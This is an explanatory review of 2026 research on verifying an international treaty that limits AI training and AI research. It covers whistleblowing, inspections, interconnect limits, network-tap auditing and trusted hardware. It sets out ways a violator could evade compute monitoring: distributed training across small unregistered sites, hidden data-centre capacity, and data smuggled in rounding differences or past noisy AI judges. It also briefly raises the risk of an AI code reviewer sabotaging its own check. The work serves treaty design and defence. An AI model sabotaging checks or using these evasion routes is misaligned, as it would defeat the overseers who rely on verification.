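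Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret programme with excellent security and hidden data centres. A known developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would be very capable, but such companies usually obey the law. Academics or other researchers with few resources might break the rules out of conviction, though they would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach.

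A ban would discourage many of these people even if inspectors never visited them, because companies would lose investors and researchers could go to prison. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold saving that now takes about four years would take more than 40 years at 10 percent of the effort. But progress might slow less than that, since some of the best researchers could be among those who continue. The threat of prison would also do little to deter the staff of a state programme, who would be working on government orders.

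The paper lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight of them address secret projects. Scher proposes paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC offers them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also proposes an international search warrant, possibly approved by a judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. He suggests following the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice inspections that a member cannot refuse. This would close the gap in the draft treaty that lets the United States or China block an inspection. However, no country has ever requested such an inspection, so the precedent shows only that states will agree to the rule.

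Twelve mechanisms apply to organisations known to be capable of banned research. Inspectors could work inside them full time, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have at American nuclear plants since 1978. An AI system could also read an organisation's code and report possible violations without showing the rest of the code to foreigners. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs, but this system would have to resist deliberate deception and not sabotage the check itself. Inspectors would also need proof that it had seen all the code. Scher warns that without safeguards, governments could use the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

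Five mechanisms cover declared chips. Inspectors could examine the code for training runs and look for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of banned research elsewhere. These checks would stop a secret laboratory from using the world's largest data centres to exploit its discoveries. Inspectors could also scan what AI models write for signs that someone is using them to do banned research. AI companies already scan for other prohibited uses, but proving to a foreign government that the scan covers everything would be much harder.

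The remaining three aim to keep dangerous tools and knowledge from spreading. For example, governments could restrict the release of models that can do AI research, much as a group of countries agreed in 2013 to control exports of hacking software. They could also keep training methods secret, as American law does with nuclear weapon designs. Scher accepts that these measures are not verification in the usual sense, but includes them because they would still give a rival more confidence. Secrecy would work only for a limited time, because a training method can be a small, easily shared piece of knowledge.

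Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. Researchers could use them to test ideas or to run AI systems that do the research. As long as most AI research needs human experts, a secret project has to recruit from a group that Scher estimates at thousands or tens of thousands of people, and any recruit might reveal it. Once AI systems can do the work, the project needs only those systems and the chips to run them. Whistleblowing and interviews, which are among the easiest mechanisms to set up, would then lose much of their value. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect.

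This also weakens the claim that the draft treaty would work "if implemented today". Scher and colleagues wrote it when existing models did not obviously seem able to advance research much on their own, so they focused on preventing new training. If models had already been able to do this, governments would also have had to control how people used them. Scher concluded in 2026 that it remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban.

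### The missing definition

Scher deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should ban. This makes the list of mechanisms useful for many possible treaties, but without that definition nobody can yet say how well the mechanisms would separate permitted from prohibited work. To measure how often a code reviewer misses violations or raises false alarms, testers need examples that everyone agrees are permitted or prohibited.

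The draft treaty doesn't draw a clear boundary between restricted and permitted research. It restricts methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" and permits work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or scientific discovery. If a laboratory developed a way to train a drug-discovery model with a tenth of the usual data, and the same method worked for general-purpose models, the project could count as either. The draft leaves such cases to a division of the technical body, which could change the boundary as the field develops.

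The difficulty of verification depends on where that boundary lies. If a treaty banned all new training, inspectors would only need to tell training from inference, a problem the team had already studied. Scher thinks most realistic bans would be harder to verify. A narrower ban would spare more harmless research, but inspectors would have to judge an experiment's purpose, and they could learn little about that from power draw and network traffic.

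## Work in 2026 on the missing technology

A cap on training depends on inspectors being able to find the chips, and on chips needing fast links to train a large model together. The need for fast links has become less certain. In distributed training, separate groups of chips each train a copy of the model and exchange corrections only occasionally, so slow links may be enough. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warned that this could help developers split their compute to stay under regulatory thresholds. Scher and Thiergart had allowed for the problem in 2024 by assuming that a cheater could cut communication 10,000-fold, but they ran no tests. In 2026 the team returned to the problem twice, first for chips outside the monitoring system and then for chips inside it.

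### Small sites outside the monitoring system

Under the draft treaty's 16-H100 registration rule, chips in different places count as one cluster if they work on a task together or if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second. The draft therefore already prohibited distributed training across small unregistered sites. Robi Rahman, a researcher on the team, studied whether governments could enforce that rule. His results appeared in April in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) and in full in May in his *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

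Rahman reviewed the published experiments and built a simulator that extends their results to larger runs. The simulated developer keeps every site below the treaty's limit, has about two years, and uses ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second. The simulator then discounts the work that the chips do:

quality-adjusted compute = operations performed × η × χ

The factor η (eta) accounts for the losses from exchanging corrections rarely, compressing them, and averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart. The factor χ (chi) is a discount for training too small a model for too long, because a small site has little memory. In the largest case, η is 0.39 and χ is 0.21. The chips have to perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations to match a 10^26 FLOP run in one data centre. Because the model is too small for that much training, it is only as good as one from an efficient central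 run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Rahman estimates that $1.6 million of hardware would be enough to pass the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Passing the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act would take $31 million, and passing the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 would take $3.8 billion. Rahman concludes that distributed training could match current frontier models, but the quality-adjusted figure supports this only weakly. At 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, it is about what the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a 2023 model, although newer training methods would produce a better model with the same compute. The result is still bad for the treaty, because it is 21 times the ceiling.

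The lowest figure is the best supported. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the treaty's ceiling. The billion-dollar figure is calculated for a run that nobody has tried. Rahman fitted the main discounts to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then extrapolated them to as many as 250 times that number.

The team's main remedy is to widen the treaty's definition of a cluster so that registration also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could hold a large model without reaching a limit on speed alone. According to the April post, the change nearly doubles the cost of secret training and forces a violator to run five times as many sites. The full study puts the cost increase at about 50 percent. Both figures are far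 below the hundredfold penalty that Scher and Thiergart wanted, so MIRI overstates the effect when it writes that the change "closes the distributed training loophole". Rahman accepts in the full study that cheating would remain possible. The rule helps mostly by making cheating easier to detect, since running more sites requires more purchases and more technicians who might talk.

Rahman rates six countermeasures as follows.

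| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against a state | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
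| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Nothing in the table rates High against a state, the opponent Scher and Thiergart had in mind. Current chips lack the location checks, and engineers cannot add them to many chips already in use. Exposure also depends on the size of the network. The April post refers to tens of thousands of sites, but every network in the full study's main results has fewer than 5,000, and $1.6 million of hardware would fill very few sites.

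Rahman therefore combines several methods, drawing on a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues that proposes six independent layers of verification. The last layer is conventional intelligence work. Investigators could look for large unexplained chip purchases much as they look for money laundering. Challenge inspections also have a precedent, since the United States and Russia conducted 18 inspections a year at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022. Rahman advises inspecting all suspected sites at the same time, because some training methods allow training to continue after a few sites are lost.

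### Slow links inside declared data centres

Inside a declared data centre, inspectors can impose limits far below the speed of a home internet connection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on real chips under Scher's supervision. They connected two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips, and installed software that recorded the traffic between them every 15 seconds. They then compared three kinds of work:

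- Ordinary training of two small language models sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers.
- Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, and video needed less because each clip took so long to compute.
- Distributed training with an exchange every 500 steps cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Each exchange still caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which set off the alarm.

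Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the basic method works and that a hard cap of 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) would keep prohibited training from finishing in a reasonable time. The second claim is convincing for ordinary training, since 10 terabytes would take almost four months to transfer. But 100 gigabytes would take only 28 hours, so the distributed test gives much stronger evidence for the alarm than for the cap. The cap would slow a frontier model far more, because a larger model has more corrections to exchange, but the evidence for this is still the kind of calculation Scher and Thiergart made in 2024.

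The limit Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose is eight times the one in their calculation, but it may still be too tight for honest users. They estimate that a group of 72 modern chips running DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, could need about 1.4 MB/s. They also leave open whether the limit would stop reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Reinforcement learning is mostly inference, so it needs less communication than pre-training.

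The test's monitoring software ran on machines that the prover would control. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable", but they think a company could install it in a couple of person-weeks, which makes it useful as a voluntary measure within one country. A treaty between rivals would need separate hardware. Amodo, an engineering firm, has built a prototype that limits bandwidth with dedicated networking processors.

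### Why totals are not enough

An interconnect limit can at best show that chips are not doing a large training run. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (June 2026), Naci Cankaya argued that states will want to know more. They might agree to run only approved models, to keep models' reasoning readable by humans, or to prohibit uses such as help with biological weapons. A model's total training FLOP, or the share of chip time that goes to inference, shows very little about whether states are complying with such rules. A data centre that spends all its time on inference could be answering customers or running an unapproved model to do AI research.

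Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass (each time a model processes an input to produce an output). The hardest violation to catch would be an approved model doing prohibited work. Cankaya expects that a system able to catch this would also catch unapproved models and hidden training.

Other members of the team are still working on coarser tools. MIRI describes a classifier by Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari that recognises training from a chip's memory use, power consumption and similar measurements, along with a way to build classifiers for disguised training. Such a tool could help enforce a cap on training, but inspectors could not use it to find out what a model was writing.

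### How Cankaya's design works

The design separates collecting evidence from examining it.

1. Inspectors enclose a group of the prover's servers, perhaps a few hundred chips, so that data can enter and leave only through monitored cables.
2. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic and computes hashes of it. A hash is a short digital fingerprint. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can recover the data from the hash alone.
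3. The tap sends the verifier signed hashes and nothing else. An optical splitter gives the prover an identical copy of the tap's output, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that no secrets have leaked.
4. The prover keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it, and a log of what the chips were doing.
5. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The prover has to supply the matching data to a sealed auditing room inside the data centre.
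6. The room holds at least three separate computer systems. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each system checks the data against the hashes, repeats the declared computation and tests whether it followed the rules.
7. If the systems agree, the result goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, it might contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about. If the systems disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

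A prover who cannot produce data that match a hash fails the check outright.

The 2024 version of re-running needs a data centre whose hardware both sides trust. Cankaya drops that requirement because nobody can prove that a complex chip contains no hidden weakness. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and Cankaya writes that they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the new design, both sides need to trust only basic physical parts, such as splitters made by fusing glass fibres, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

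Each side can use untrusted AI chips for the heavy calculation. A small trusted device gives the chips the inputs but withholds the output that the prover declared, so a compromised chip cannot copy it.

Much of the equipment is similar to existing commercial products. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to tap and record its network traffic. Cankaya wants to add the system to existing data centres in weeks or months, at less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 percent. Nobody has yet built the whole system to test these design targets.

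### Whether the checks would catch a cheat

Random sampling can detect violations with few checks. If a fraction p of the records break the rules and the verifier examines n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1 percent and the verifier examines 3,000 records a day, the chance is 95 percent after one day and 99.75 percent after two, however large the data centre. The formula assumes that the records are complete and that the verifier identifies every violation in the records it examines, and both assumptions are harder to satisfy than the sample size.

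Repeating a computation can give a slightly different result, because chips round numbers as they add them and may add them in a different order. If a verifier accepts an approximate match, a cheat can hide information in the differences. Cankaya showed with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, that a verifier can reproduce inference exactly, even on different hardware, if it knows what type of chip and software the original run used, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the model processed at once.

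A reader of the paper's online version objected that exact repetition requires all the software in a data centre to behave predictably, and that one update could prevent exact repetition. Cankaya replied that inference software usually gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training. Cankaya proposes to begin with inference and to audit finished models until checks on training are ready. This plan would suit a ban on all large training, because inspectors could treat any traffic that declared inference doesn't explain as suspicious. It would suit the draft treaty's middle tier much less, because developers in that tier may train models with approved methods.

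Another reader objected that false alarms could hide cheating. Cankaya's design would use AI systems to judge whether a model's outputs show prohibited use, and such judges make mistakes. Suppose 0.1 percent of requests are violations and the AI judge wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. A sample of 3,000 requests would then contain about 3 real violations and produce about 30 false alarms. If inspectors learned to dismiss most of the judge's flags, a cheat wouldn't need to keep violations out of the sample.

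Cankaya had raised this problem in the paper: a failed check could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray. Cankaya proposes testing the system until both sides know its usual errors, and agreeing in advance on a series of further disclosures that ends in a finding of malice or malfunction. But the paper doesn't cover the investigation itself. The objection is strongest for rules about how people use a model. Checking whether a model is on an approved list gives a yes or no answer and should cause far fewer disputes.

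The design also covers only the chips that inspectors know about, so it does not make secret data centres any easier to find. When a reader pointed out that a government could build one, Cankaya agreed, called the problem very important, and said the solutions were probably more political than technical.

### Trusted hardware as an alternative

Cankaya avoids depending on trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected parts of chips, because rival states are unlikely to trust the companies that make them. Gloria Z (2026) is more hopeful about TEEs in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Gloria Z argues that companies such as Apple and Google already use them to keep AI users' data private, so commercial demand will pay for some of the work a treaty needs. The post comes from a MIRI fellowship and does not necessarily give the institute's view.

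Their speed is no longer much of an obstacle, even for models too large for one chip. In 2026 OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, reported that protection added only 5 to 7 percent to inference time on a model with 744 billion weights. In August its software ran an evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model while hiding the tests from the developer and the model from the evaluators. Google DeepMind and the Singapore AI Safety Institute took part. This is much closer to the authenticated evaluations Scher and Thiergart wanted than anything available when they wrote.

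Security has improved less clearly. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that broke the service's privacy protections. Meta has fixed them all. Gloria Z expects that years of such testing could deal with most software flaws and many physical attacks, and that open chip designs could help if companies made the effort.

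Two problems with TEEs have no settled solution. First, a TEE can prove what one protected program is doing, but the same machine may be running another program alongside it. Gloria Z calculates that an operator who hid 1 percent of the capacity of a 10,000-chip data centre could reach the treaty's 10^24 FLOP ceiling in about 100 days. Second, chip makers create the keys that sign a TEE's reports, and anyone who controls those keys can forge a report. A state with influence over a chip maker might do this. TEEs are therefore nearly ready for companies that want to reassure customers, but governments that suspect each other will need much more work on them.

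### How soon any of this could work

Most of the equipment for a treaty is still at the stage of designs and small tests.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnect limits | A software test on four chips and Amodo's hardware prototype | Protection against false reports, and tests in working data centres |
| Network taps | Commercial taps, and prototypes for AI verification by Amodo and another group, Ulyssean | A tested version that rival states could use together |
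| Exact re-running | A demonstration of inference on a small model | An efficient version, and a method for training |
| Auditing room | A design | Construction, secure installation and attempts to break it |
| Blocking of hidden radio and power-line signals | A survey of possible defences | Shielding and filters that factories can produce in quantity |
| TEEs | Commercial services and the August 2026 evaluation | A full account of each chip's work, and keys that do not depend on trusting chip makers |

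The next step for the taps is a demonstration device. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) expect it to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their estimate does not cover making the device withstand a hostile state, which would take longer.

Outside estimates are longer than Cankaya's weeks or months. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, estimates that several measures would take around a year to put in place, including re-running with very little room for hidden data. Its author guesses that any one of them would probably make training with current methods infeasible, and that developers would need at least another year to find a way around it. Governments could use that time to build stronger security into chips.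 *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates a few years under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, but it is not fully an outside estimate because Scher is a co-author.

These estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Cankaya's target covers installing a finished system from parts that factories already make. The 2024 estimates also cover research and development. The essay accepts defences that developers might defeat after a year. The one-year figure depends on AI not greatly speeding up the search for new training methods. If it does, the defences might fail before governments have anything stronger to replace them.
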